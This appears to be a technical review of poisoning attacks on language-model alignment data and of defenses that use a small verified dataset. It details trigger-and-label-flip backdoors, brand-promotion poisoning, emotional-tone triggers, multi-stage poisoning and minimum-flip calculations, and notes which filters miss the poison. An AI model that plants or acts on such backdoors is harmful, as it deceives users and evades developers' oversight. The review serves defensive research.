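# Using a small trusted dataset to detect or neutralize poisoning in large alignment datasets

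## The problem: a few verified examples and a large unverified corpus

In a data poisoning attack, someone plants or alters training examples so that the finished machine-learning model behaves as the attacker wants. Language models are open to this during alignment, the stage in which a developer trains a model that can already continue text to answer helpfully and refuse dangerous requests. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that developers may gather the data for this stage from many people. A modern alignment corpus holds hundreds of thousands or millions of examples, too many for anyone to read. However, developers can check a much smaller collection one example at a time, and researchers have proposed several ways to use it to find the poison in the large corpus or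 undo its effect.

### How examples shape a model

Alignment data come mainly in two forms, demonstrations and preference pairs. A demonstration is a prompt with a response for the model to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on demonstrations by minimizing −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to response y after prompt x, so each demonstration makes its response more likely. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label marking the better one. *WildTrace* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which data a model was trained on, lists three usual components of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning.

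For example, a user asks what to drink with breakfast. Response A lists coffee, tea, juice and water and leaves the choice to the user's taste. Response B recommends only Tansley tea, an invented brand. A labeler prefers Response A.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first uses such pairs to train a reward model, which gives every response a score r(x, y). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual recipe. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a labeler prefers A depends only on the difference between the two scores:

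P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

L = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Suppose the reward model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, σ(0.8) is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. Equal scores would have given a loss of 0.69, so the model has already absorbed part of what the label has to offer. Once the reward model is ready, the developer trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for straying from its starting point:

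maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before this stage, KL measures how far the two have diverged, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Anything the reward model has learned from a poisoned pair reaches the language model through r.

DPO does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best solution to the problem above ties the reward to β · log(π / π₀), plus a term that cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

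L = −log σ(β · log[π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)] − β · log[π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)])

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of A from −40 to −35 and lowered that of B from −30 to −33. The log-ratios are then +5 and −3. Multiplying their difference, 8, by β gives 0.8, so the loss is again 0.37. B is still more likely than A, but the loss depends only on how much each log-probability has changed from its value under π₀.

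If the label is reversed, the loss on the pair rises to 1.17 and training pushes the model toward B. It also pushes harder, because the gradient weights each pair by how badly the model misorders it relative to the label. The weight is 0.31 with the right label and 0.69 with the wrong one. If the model had already learned the correct order with a margin of 3 instead of 0.8, the weights would be about 0.05 and 0.95, and one reversed pair would push as hard as twenty correctly labeled copies.

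### Where the data come from, and who can write into them

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, describes one corpus in unusual detail. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained on 2,268,468 demonstrations. About 83,000 of the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of conversations between members of the public and a chatbot, and 6,800 came from OpenAssistant, a crowdsourced project. Other language models, including DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote the responses. The team also built 200,000 preference pairs without human ranking. For each prompt, it labeled a strong model's response as better and a much weaker model's response as worse, and it applied its content filters only to the better one. A fifth of these prompts also came from WildChat. An outsider can get a prompt into such a corpus by chatting with a service that later releases its logs, but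 would have to tamper with the models that write the responses to control what they contain.

Alignment data is more exposed to poisoning when people write or rank the responses. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI has thousands of contractors improving its models and that several lost the work for using AI to do it. They were taking a shortcut rather than sabotaging the data, but a contractor who can pass off a chatbot's text as human work could presumably submit poisoned examples too. Contributing to data from public forums is even easier. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) tested their attacks on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which uses Reddit comments as responses and derives the labels from votes, so anyone with an account can contribute to both. *Engineers Deploy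 “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a campaign that already tries to corrupt scraped data by giving website owners faulty code to hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers. The campaign targets bulk web text rather than alignment data, and it is unclear how many sites have joined.

Attackers can also poison alignment data through user feedback. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. *WildReward* (2026) likewise trains reward models on everyday interactions with users. Any user can contribute feedback, and experiments in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) planted content in a model through feedback from users with no special access.

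*The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a study of image generators, describes how crowdsourcing platforms mix in questions with known answers and keep a trust score for each labeler. These questions are a small trusted set, but they test the labelers, not the material. The attacker in the study contributes pairs and leaves the labeling to honest people, so these checks don't detect the attack.

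Training lacks this opening when a fixed rule scores the responses, for instance by checking a mathematical answer, because it uses no outside preference labels, as *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes. Such rules cover questions with checkable answers. For general chat, the Olmo 3 team also used another language model as the judge.

### Error and attack

Ordinary preference data contain plenty of mistakes, because people get tired, read too fast, or disagree. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a detector to find suspicious pairs in Anthropic-HH, a public collection of human preference labels, and had people re-examine 100 of them. The annotators judged 47 to be mislabeled. Because the detector had selected these pairs, 47 percent is not an estimate for the whole collection. Nothing in the finding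 points to an attack.

Labeling error of this kind is not aimed at anything, and a result from Yang and colleagues helps to show what difference the aim makes. They studied DPO on a simplified class of models, the log-linear ones, and proved that reversing one label shifts the gradient by a fixed vector, whatever state the model is in. The shifts from many reversed labels therefore add up. Imagine some behavior on which the clean data are neutral, and 100 reversed labels that each move the gradient one unit for or against it. If the directions fall at random, the total will typically be around 10 units, the square root of 100. An attacker who picks all 100 to point the same way gets 100. (In a full neural network the individual shifts change as training proceeds, so the sum is only a guide.)

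Bias falls between the two because it has a direction, although nobody chose a target. Labelers may prefer long answers, or flattering ones. The GPT-4o update, for example, added a training signal based on users' clicks, which can favor agreeable responses. OpenAI believes this signal helped weaken the main one, which had limited flattery. The company began to withdraw the update within days. A defender looking only at the data might find it hard to tell such a bias from a poisoning campaign.

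Random error and deliberate poisoning still differ in ways that matter in practice. Random error tends to degrade a model's performance on all kinds of input, so standard tests usually detect it, but an attacker can confine the damage to inputs that nobody tests. Random error also doesn't change when the developer installs a filter, whereas an attacker who learns of the filter can redesign the poison to pass it. A preference pair that conflicts with the trusted set may also reflect honest disagreement rather than an attack. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, warns that automated cleaning can remove minority viewpoints.

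### The basic terms, on one example

Suppose the seller of Tansley tea wants an assistant to recommend the brand whenever a prompt contains the words "on a rainy morning". Those words are the trigger, and the backdoor is the behavior they switch on in a model that otherwise gives balanced advice about drinks. Attackers have also used themes and even a change of language as triggers, according to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The survey separately covers cases in which a model's behavior changes generally, without a trigger, and reports that entirely benign fine-tuning data can also cause such a change.

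The seller can plant the backdoor in several ways. The crudest is to flip a label. The seller finds a pair in which someone asks what to drink on a rainy morning and the balanced answer is correctly labeled as better, then reverses the label. Anyone who reads the pair will see that the label is wrong. The seller might instead add new examples, such as a demonstration that answers the rainy-morning question by promoting Tansley tea.

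In a subtler, clean-label attack, the seller submits a rainy-morning question with two harmless answers. One is well written and mentions Tansley tea among other sensible choices, while the other is clumsy and doesn't mention it. An honest labeler picks the well-written answer, and an inspector agrees. One such pair is unremarkable, but across several hundred, the brand and the trigger become associated with the preferred answer. Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than attacks that control the labels, but that these backdoors assume a more realistic attacker.

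To measure the result, the developer asks the finished model 200 rainy-morning questions. If 150 of the answers recommend Tansley tea, the attack success rate is 75 percent. The same questions without the trigger give a baseline, say 4 recommendations out of 200, or 2 percent.

Two further measures of a filter are its recall, the share of poisoned examples it catches, and its false positive rate, the share of clean examples it wrongly flags. Suppose the seller planted 500 of the 100,000 pairs in a corpus, and the filter flags 450 of those along with 995 of the 99,500 clean pairs. Its recall is 90 percent and its false positive rate is 1 percent. But more than two thirds of the 1,445 flagged pairs are clean, and 50 poisoned pairs go unflagged.

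### The defender's position

The defender, usually the developer, has k examples that people have carefully verified and n unverified examples, where k is far smaller than n. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), a study of how to tune DPO, started with 2,152,112 demonstrations and 259,922 preference pairs, both from the Olmo project. The researchers discarded some 208,000 demonstrations with missing or invalid fields, a check of format rather than content. They used the preference data unchanged, apart from setting a few pairs aside for validation. Reading the full set of demonstrations at one minute each would take one person about 18 working years.

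An unknown share of the n examples is poisoned, possibly none. The defender does not know the trigger or the behavior behind it. The trusted set contains good examples and, if the verifiers did their job, no poisoned ones. This makes the defender's task harder than in many experiments. Min and colleagues worked with 15,000 training pairs and trusted sets of 2,629 and 171, but they built each set to expose a bias they already had in mind, the larger for a preference for length and the smaller for flattery. A defender facing an unknown attacker cannot tailor the set in this way.

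The defender has some advantages. In the setting that Li and colleagues call the most common in the literature, the attacker can insert training examples but cannot directly change the model's parameters. The defender therefore decides what to train on and how, can train several times, and can inspect the result. But Vassilev and colleagues caution that finding poison in a large corpus may still be very difficult. The question is whether the defender can use the small verified set to check the large one.

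Defenders can use the trusted set at four points in the training process. Before training, they can filter the corpus by comparing each unverified example with the trusted ones and dropping those that don't fit. This filter will miss poison that looks normal, so after a trial run they can trace poison by its influence, estimating which training examples make the model worse on the trusted set. If too many examples are doubtful to remove one by one, they can keep the corpus and correct the training loss, using the trusted labels to estimate how often the other labels are wrong or to decide how much weight each example deserves. If the model has already learned the poison, they can keep training it on clean data to try to overwrite the backdoor, even if they don't know which examples were bad.

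## Known attacks on preference and demonstration data

How much a trusted set can reveal depends on what the attacker changed. Some attackers reverse labels without changing the text, while others rewrite responses or add a trigger to prompts. Some want a universal backdoor, which makes a model comply with harmful requests on any topic. Others want to promote a brand or a particular answer, or to make the model worse overall. Since 2023, researchers have tested most combinations of these methods and goals on a few public datasets, using open models of at most 32 billion parameters.

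### Early attacks on the full RLHF pipeline

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested whether a dishonest annotator could plant a universal backdoor. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and the harmlessness part of Anthropic-HH, about 42,500 preference pairs. They added a fixed trigger word to the prompt in a random share of the pairs and reversed the label, so that the more harmful response was labeled as preferred.

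The reward model was easy to corrupt. Trained on clean data, the 7-billion-parameter version gave the safer response the higher score in 73 percent of test pairs, whether or not the prompt contained the trigger. When 0.5 percent of the training pairs (about 212) were poisoned, its accuracy was 74.5 percent on ordinary prompts but 42.5 percent on prompts with the trigger. At 5 percent poison, accuracy with the trigger fell to 28 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the reward model had largely learned to rank harmful responses first when the trigger appeared.

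Getting the backdoor into the language model took far more poisoned data. After reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for this stage, the trigger had a clear effect only when at least 5 percent of the pairs were poisoned. This held for both model sizes. Three percent was enough if PPO made two passes over the prompts, though the backdoor was weaker. It was also enough if the attacker poisoned only prompts about one topic, but then the backdoor hardly spread to other topics.

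The researchers assumed, in the attacker's favor, that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts during reinforcement learning and that nobody checks the labels. They also left the poisoned examples in the demonstrations used for supervised fine-tuning before that stage. They state that the attack works without this, but a 2026 experiment, described below, gives some reason to doubt it.

At a 5 percent poisoning rate, someone reviewing the data would have found the same odd word at the end of about 2,100 prompts, often with a label that was plainly wrong. The harmful content alone would not have stood out, because a dataset for teaching refusals is full of harmful prompts.

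Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, changed only labels, which left no obvious clue in the text. They wanted to make a model's answers longer, which costs customers more when they pay by the token. Their method, RankPoison, reversed 5 percent of the harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of about 330,000 response pairs. It selected pairs in which the longer response had been rejected and a clean reward model scored the two responses almost equally.

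A LLaMA-7B model trained on labels poisoned by RankPoison gave longer answers than the clean model on 73.1 percent of prompts, and the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens. Flipping labels at random among the pairs in which the longer response had lost produced longer answers on only 57.1 percent of prompts. Random flips also harmed safety more, raising the share of harmful answers from 7.4 to 13.7 percent, compared with 9.9 percent for RankPoison. RankPoison's selection of pairs therefore made the attack stronger and harder to notice. A version triggered by a common question word worked about as well, lengthening answers on 70 percent of prompts with the word and 54 percent without it.

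A reviewer would see about 16,500 reversed labels on genuine text, most of them on pairs where the safety judgment was close. Reading pairs one at a time would reveal little. The only visible pattern is in the overall statistics, where longer responses win more often than they should.

### Promoting a brand or a single answer

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran an attack similar to the Tansley tea attack, but without a trigger. They added 3,500 new pairs to the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (1 percent of its size) and 2,000 to the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH (4.6 percent). In most of the new pairs, the preferred response was a good existing answer that a language model had rewritten to mention a chosen company, organization or group positively or negatively. Other pairs taught the reward model to penalize mentions with the opposite sentiment.

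The reward model had 3 billion parameters and the language model 11 billion, both from the FLAN-T5 family. For the reinforcement-learning stage, the researchers used a simple method called best-of-N. The language model generated 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model selected the best, and the language model was trained on the selected answers. They ran this cycle three times.

The researchers tested 24 attacks, one for each combination of six names, two sentiments and two datasets. They counted an attack as successful if the share of answers with the desired mention kept rising and ended at 10 percent or more, and 18 attacks succeeded. In ten of these, all promoting a name positively, the share reached at least 95 percent. Negative mentions were harder to induce, and in five attacks their share ended at 3 percent or less.

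A model that praises a soft drink in nearly every answer, whatever the question, will soon be noticed, but the poisoning is much harder to see in the data. The reworked responses were very similar to the originals in wording and meaning, and the reward model's accuracy on clean pairs stayed at about 72 percent. A reviewer reading the preferred responses would find sensible answers that happen to mention a company, and might learn more by counting how often each name appears.

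An attacker can also promote a response by reversing preference labels, without writing any new text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, took the response that a clean reward model scored lowest and tried to raise it above the others by reversing labels on similar responses. In a single run with a LLaMA-7B reward model and a 30,000-pair version of PKU-SafeRLHF, they succeeded completely by reversing 0.3 percent of the labels, or about 90. After RLHF, the language model chose a randomly selected target response 93 percent of the time with 1 percent of labels reversed and 99 percent with 5 percent reversed, compared with less than 1 percent without an attack.

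The attack needed only 90 flipped labels, partly because its aim is narrow and partly because the dataset contains many nearly identical responses to a limited set of prompts, so a few flips can overturn most of the comparisons that bear on the target. With a recommendation dataset, the researchers needed to flip 5 percent of the labels for complete success.

A reviewer would see unaltered text and a small cluster of surprising labels on similar responses. Wu and colleagues argue that even manual screening cannot reliably identify such labels, because an unusual preference may be sincere. They also tried removing statistical outliers, removing pairs with high loss, and randomizing labels during training to limit the influence of any one label. None significantly affected the attack in the language-model setting.

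### Attacks on DPO

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, repeated Rando and Tramèr's trigger-and-flip attack on the same data, but trained with DPO. They used 7-billion-parameter models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma families. They tried poisoning random pairs, and also tried training a model on the clean data and poisoning the pairs it ranked with the largest margin. Once reversed, such pairs have a high loss and strongly influence the model, as the previous section explains.

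GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the triggered answers from 1 to 5. For Llama 2 after five passes over the data, 0.5 percent of selected poison, about 212 pairs, produced an average rating of 3.42. Random poison produced an average of 2.26 at 0.5 percent and had to make up 4 percent of the data to reach the same level (3.43).

The often-quoted figure of 0.5 percent needs two qualifications. First, selecting the poison made almost no difference after longer training; after two passes, selected poison scored 2.09 and random poison 1.99. Second, the most influential pairs depend on the model. Those for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two models, so an attacker who guesses the wrong model loses most of the advantage. Without a trigger, the attack was much weaker. Even with selection, it required poisoning about a quarter of the dataset, which the researchers consider impractical.

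Here too, a reviewer would see a repeated trigger and reversed labels. The errors should be fairly obvious to a person because the selected pairs are those with the clearest preference according to the clean model. Automatic filters did worse. Outlier detection on a model's internal representations or gradients did not separate the poison from the clean data, and removing the 10 percent of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poison. Removing the 10 percent with the *lowest* loss caught about 60 percent of the selected poison, presumably because the model had learned the trigger so well, but it missed most of the randomly chosen poison.

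In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained with DPO. In one attack, they poisoned 3 percent of Anthropic-HH by having a language model lightly edit preferred responses to mention a brand or a political subject. The trigger was an ordinary short question at the end of the prompt. They measured how much more often the brand or subject came up in triggered answers than in a clean model's answers.

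The increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were not reliably safer, and the effect of size evidently depends on the model family. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In the Llama 2 family, it fell from 67 points at 7 billion to 12 at 13 billion.

More poison had a disproportionate effect. Fu and colleagues varied the share r of poisoned pairs up to 5 percent and fitted a curve to the frequency f with which the target appeared. For one brand and Llama-3-8B, the fit was

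log f = 143.37 r − 7.41

Every additional percentage point of poison therefore multiplies the frequency by about four. The formula gives mentions in 0.25 percent of answers at 1 percent poison, 4.5 percent at 3 percent and almost 80 percent at 5 percent. So a filter that removes part of the poison could remove most of its effect, at least for this model and this kind of attack. The next section covers whether the share or the absolute number of poisoned examples matters more.

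The choice of trigger also made a large difference. The ordinary closing question raised Llama-3-8B's mentions of the brand by only 6 points, whereas some phrases unrelated to the conversation, which are among the easiest triggers for a reviewer to notice, raised them by more than 90.

A second attack reduced the quality of triggered answers. The researchers flipped labels in 5 percent of UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores qualities such as helpfulness and honesty separately. They tended to choose pairs of answers with similar overall quality so that the flips would be less obvious. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, but honesty fell by no more than 12.

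Finally, they tested whether triggers absent from the training data could also activate a backdoor. Each prompt stated the current year, and the poisoned pairs used two particular years. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score dropped from 63 to 27 on prompts with those years. It was also low, at 28 and 32, for the next two years, which had not appeared in training. Searching the corpus for a known trigger would therefore not reveal everything that activates such a backdoor.

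### An emotional tone as the trigger

Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, extended this idea to a trigger with no fixed wording. Their backdoor is meant to activate when a user makes a violent request in an angry tone. They had GPT-4.1 write thousands of angry sentences on different topics and in different styles, and chose a representative sample. They then attached these sentences to violent prompts in Anthropic-HH and reversed the labels.

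After DPO on data with 1 percent poison, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 71.7 percent of violent requests that used new angry phrasings. With 10 percent poison, it did so for 85.6 percent. For comparison, the researchers trained a backdoor with a fixed rare word as the trigger. At 1 percent poison, that backdoor worked on 71.0 percent of requests containing the word, but on only 47.8 percent of requests with angry phrasings.

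The 47.8 percent rate is high for a model that was not trained with angry phrases as triggers. Other additions to the prompt may also activate the fixed-word backdoor, or these lightly trained models may tend to comply with angry users anyway. (They gave harmful answers to about 24 percent of ordinary inputs.) Either way, only about 24 of the 71.7 percentage points can clearly be attributed to the emotional trigger. At 10 percent poison, the figure is about 34 points.

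The poison is hard to find by its wording because each phrasing occurs only two to four times at the sizes tested and the text reads naturally. Adding the phrases increased perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, by 2.7 percent, compared with 59 percent for the fixed word. A reviewer who reads both responses can still see that the more harmful one is marked as better.

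Six existing defenses did little to stop the attack on Llama-3.2-1B with 10 percent poison. Five of them, including filters that look for odd words or unusual internal representations, reduced the attack's success rate on new phrasings from 75.8 percent to between 70.5 and 75.2 percent. The sixth, which blends the poisoned model's parameters with those of other models, reduced it to 53.2 percent. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 audit the data, it caught more poison and flagged fewer clean examples if they told it which emotion to look for, and did better still if they described the style of the phrases, but a real defender would not have this information.

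### Poison in more than one training stage

Developers usually train on demonstrations, then on preferences, and the two datasets may come from different sources. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, published in June 2026, examined the effect of poisoning both. The experiments used Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The 24,500 demonstrations included 4,500 that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. In a small share of these, the researchers added an ordinary-sounding sentence to the prompt as the trigger and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer.

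Poisoning 90 examples, which made up 2 percent of the refusals and less than 0.4 percent of all the demonstrations, was enough for an attack success rate above 90 percent after supervised fine-tuning. Further training on clean preference data, with either DPO or PPO, reduced the success rate to nearly zero. A developer who tested the finished model would probably conclude that the backdoor was gone.

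Poisoning a small share of the preference pairs easily brought the harmful behavior back. On the smallest Qwen3 model, poisoning the demonstrations alone produced no harmful answers after DPO, even with 4 percent of the refusals poisoned. Poisoning 1.5 percent of the preference pairs alone gave an attack success rate of 92.8 percent, and poisoning 0.5 percent of the refusals together with 1 percent of the pairs gave 100 percent.

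The researchers describe the last two as equal budgets, but the percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes. If they used all of the roughly 42,500 harmlessness pairs, 1.5 percent is about 640 pairs, while the combined attack used only about 23 demonstrations and 425 pairs. The combined attack was stronger despite using about 30 percent fewer poisoned examples.

With PPO, the stages depended on each other even more. Poisoning 5 percent of the pairs used for the reward model had almost no effect by itself, but it worked on the larger models when the demonstrations were also poisoned. Rando and Tramèr reported a 5 percent threshold, but their main experiments also had poisoned demonstrations. The models and training settings differ, so the two results do not directly contradict each other, but 5 percent may not be enough if the demonstrations are clean.

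The two studies also differ on whether supervised fine-tuning on poisoned data alone produces a backdoor that works on new topics. Rando and Tramèr found that it did not, but in the 2026 experiments the backdoor worked on new harmful questions. A likely reason is that the later poison replaced explicit refusals with full harmful answers, while the earlier poison used the often short and vague replies in Anthropic-HH.

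The order of the stages also matters. A clean DPO stage between poisoned demonstrations and a poisoned PPO stage largely suppressed the backdoor, and the reward model could not restore it. Poison introduced during DPO survived into PPO. In another test, two independent attackers used different triggers at different stages. Both triggers shifted Llama's answers after DPO, but the later attacker's trigger had a far greater effect.

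The poisoned demonstrations are blatant, each pairing a harmful request with a full answer, but there are only a couple of dozen among 24,500. The poisoned preference data has reversed labels and a recurring sentence that a reviewer could mistake for a user's habit of speech. Reviewing only one of the two datasets would miss the half of the attack that is in the other.

### How few flips an attacker needs

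These experiments show that certain attacks work with certain amounts of poison, but a cleverer attacker might need less. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, studied the minimum for an attacker who can reverse labels but cannot touch the text. They consider a reward model that computes d fixed features of a response and takes a weighted sum of them, with weights w. For pair i, let φᵢ be the difference between the features of the two responses and θᵢ the probability that the label favors the first one. Setting the gradient of the expected Bradley-Terry loss to zero gives

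Σ φᵢ σ(w · φᵢ) = Σ φᵢ θᵢ

The labels appear only on the right-hand side, in d sums that each run over all n pairs. Two sets of labels with the same sums therefore produce the same reward model. Since n is usually much larger than d, many sets of labels have the same sums, and the attacker can choose the one with the fewest flips.

For example, suppose a single feature measures how warmly a response describes Tansley tea. The responses differ by 1 on this feature in four pairs and by 4 in a fifth, and all five labels favor the warmer response. Reversing only the fifth label lowers the sum by 4, as much as reversing the other four together.

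Kusaka and colleagues turn this into an optimization problem that standard software can solve. Given any label-flipping attack, the solution is a set of label changes that has the same effect with no more flips. They also prove a lower limit on the number of flips an attack needs. Let v be the part of the intended label change that affects the reward model, with one entry per pair. The attack then needs at least Σ vᵢ² / max |vᵢ| flips. If v is 0.01 for each of 10,000 pairs, the minimum is 100 flips.

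The result is exact only if the attacker can adjust label probabilities and the features stay fixed during training. These conditions are idealized, since a real label is either reversed or not. Even so, the result implies that measured attacks such as RankPoison do not show how few flips are needed, and that an attack with fewer flips may reverse different labels from the ones a defender's filter has learned to recognize.

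### DPO, reward models and fixed rules as targets

In RLHF, a reward model is easier to corrupt than the language model trained on its scores. DPO has no such second step for an attack to get through. DPO and reward-model training use the same form of loss function, so the difference comes from how a poisoned pair affects the language model. In DPO, each pair directly raises the probability of one response and lowers that of the other. In RLHF, the pair changes only the reward model's scores. The language model then trains on its own responses, which the attacker can neither write nor label. The corrupted reward model can therefore reinforce the behavior the attacker wants only if the language model produces it during training.

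In best-of-N sampling with 32 independent answers, a model that mentions a brand in 0.1 percent of its answers has about a 3 percent chance (1 − 0.999³²) of mentioning it at least once. At a mention rate of 5.3 percent, the chance is 82 percent, and every attack by Baumgärtner and colleagues above that mention rate succeeded. The reward model also had to be sufficiently corrupted. In nearly all the successful attacks, it scored the promotional response above the original preferred one at least 82.8 percent of the time.

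The same reasoning explains why poisoned demonstrations help the attack so much with PPO. They make the model produce the behavior often enough for the reward model to reinforce it. It also suggests using a clean reward model as a defense. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used one to select among a poisoned language model's answers, it selected few promotional answers until they made up the majority. They recommend taking the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the demonstrations.

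Selecting influential pairs also helped attackers much more against DPO than against PPO. Rando and Tramèr had tried poisoning the pairs with the greatest difference in harmfulness and found little benefit, and Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the two-step structure of RLHF weakens such attacks. The gap between DPO and PPO can be small, though. With 1 percent poison, the emotional backdoor worked on 62 percent of new phrasings in Gemma-2B after DPO and 57 percent after PPO. This model gave harmful answers to more than a fifth of ordinary inputs, so reinforcement learning may have had many harmful answers to reward.

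Switching from DPO to another direct preference optimization method offers little protection. Fu and colleagues compared five direct methods on Llama-2-7B. The targeted quality fell by an average of 30 points with DPO and 23 with identity preference optimization, the most resistant alternative. With a DPO variant designed to tolerate wrong labels, it fell by 29.

Rule-based rewards prevent attacks that reverse preference labels, because they don't use any. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a program scores them, and training favors those that score better than the rest of the group. An attacker would have to tamper with the program or the answer key instead. An attack is also possible if untrusted machines generate the responses, and *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* cites a successful one.

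But a model usually learns from demonstrations before rule-based training, and those demonstrations are still just as exposed to poisoning. Rule-based training may be worse than clean preference training at suppressing a backdoor they contain. The clean preference data in the 2026 experiments included harmful requests and favored safer responses, which pushed against the backdoor. A reward for correct arithmetic would not push against a backdoor that changes what the model recommends on a rainy morning.

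### Traces left for a filter

Most of these attacks leave labels that a careful reader could recognize as wrong. The exceptions are attacks that reverse preferences between responses of similar quality or insert well-written promotional answers. These are detectable mainly through patterns across many examples.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Aim | Share poisoned | What a filter could find |
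|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and labels | Universal backdoor | 0.5% for the reward model, 5% for the full pipeline | A repeated odd word, with labels that favor harmful responses |
| Wang and colleagues | Labels only | Longer answers | 5% | Longer responses winning too many close calls |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | New pairs with reworked responses | Promotion or criticism of a name | 1% and 4.6% of pairs | One name appearing unusually often, with a consistent sentiment |
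| Wu and colleagues | Labels only | Promotion or demotion of one response | 0.3% for the reward model, 1–5% for the full pipeline | A cluster of unexpected labels on similar responses |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Prompts and labels | Universal backdoor | 0.5% if selected, 4–5% if random | A repeated trigger, with reversals of clear preferences |
| Fu and colleagues, promotion | Prompts and responses | Mentions of a name when triggered | 3% | A common phrase that coincides with one name |
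| Fu and colleagues, degradation | Prompts and labels | Worse answers when triggered | 5% | A common phrase, with reversed labels on pairs of similar quality |
| Dutta and colleagues | Prompts and labels | Harmful answers to angry, violent requests | 1% and 10% | No fixed wording; labels that favor harm when the user is angry |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Demonstrations, prompts and labels | Universal backdoor | 0.5% of refusals plus 1% of pairs | A few harmful demonstrations, and the same sentence beside reversed labels in the preference data |
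| Kusaka and colleagues | Labels only | Any reward model that reversed labels can produce | The calculated minimum | Fewer reversed labels, possibly on different pairs from those in the original attack |

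## How much poison a filter may leave behind

No filter catches every poisoned example, so a defender choosing one needs to know how many it can miss before an attack succeeds. That limit depends on whether the attack requires a certain share of the corpus to be poisoned or a certain number of examples. A defender can dilute leftover poison with clean data if the share matters, but if the number matters, a larger corpus gives no protection and offers an attacker more places to plant the same few hundred examples.

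### A near-constant number of documents

The best evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters comes from pretraining, the stage before alignment in which a model learns to continue text, mostly from the web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). To try to make the models produce gibberish whenever they met a trigger, the researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

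The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. Text was visibly degraded at a rise of 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035 percent for the smallest.

Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could hide the effect of diluting the poison when model and corpus grow together. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. The backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents.

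They found a similar pattern when they resumed pretraining Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 percent, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed somewhat more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples used for a single update. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behavior.

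Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to alignment. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed, and varied the amount of ordinary instruction data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. If m is the number of poisoned examples and n the size of the dataset, this curve fits the attack success rate:

success = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^m)

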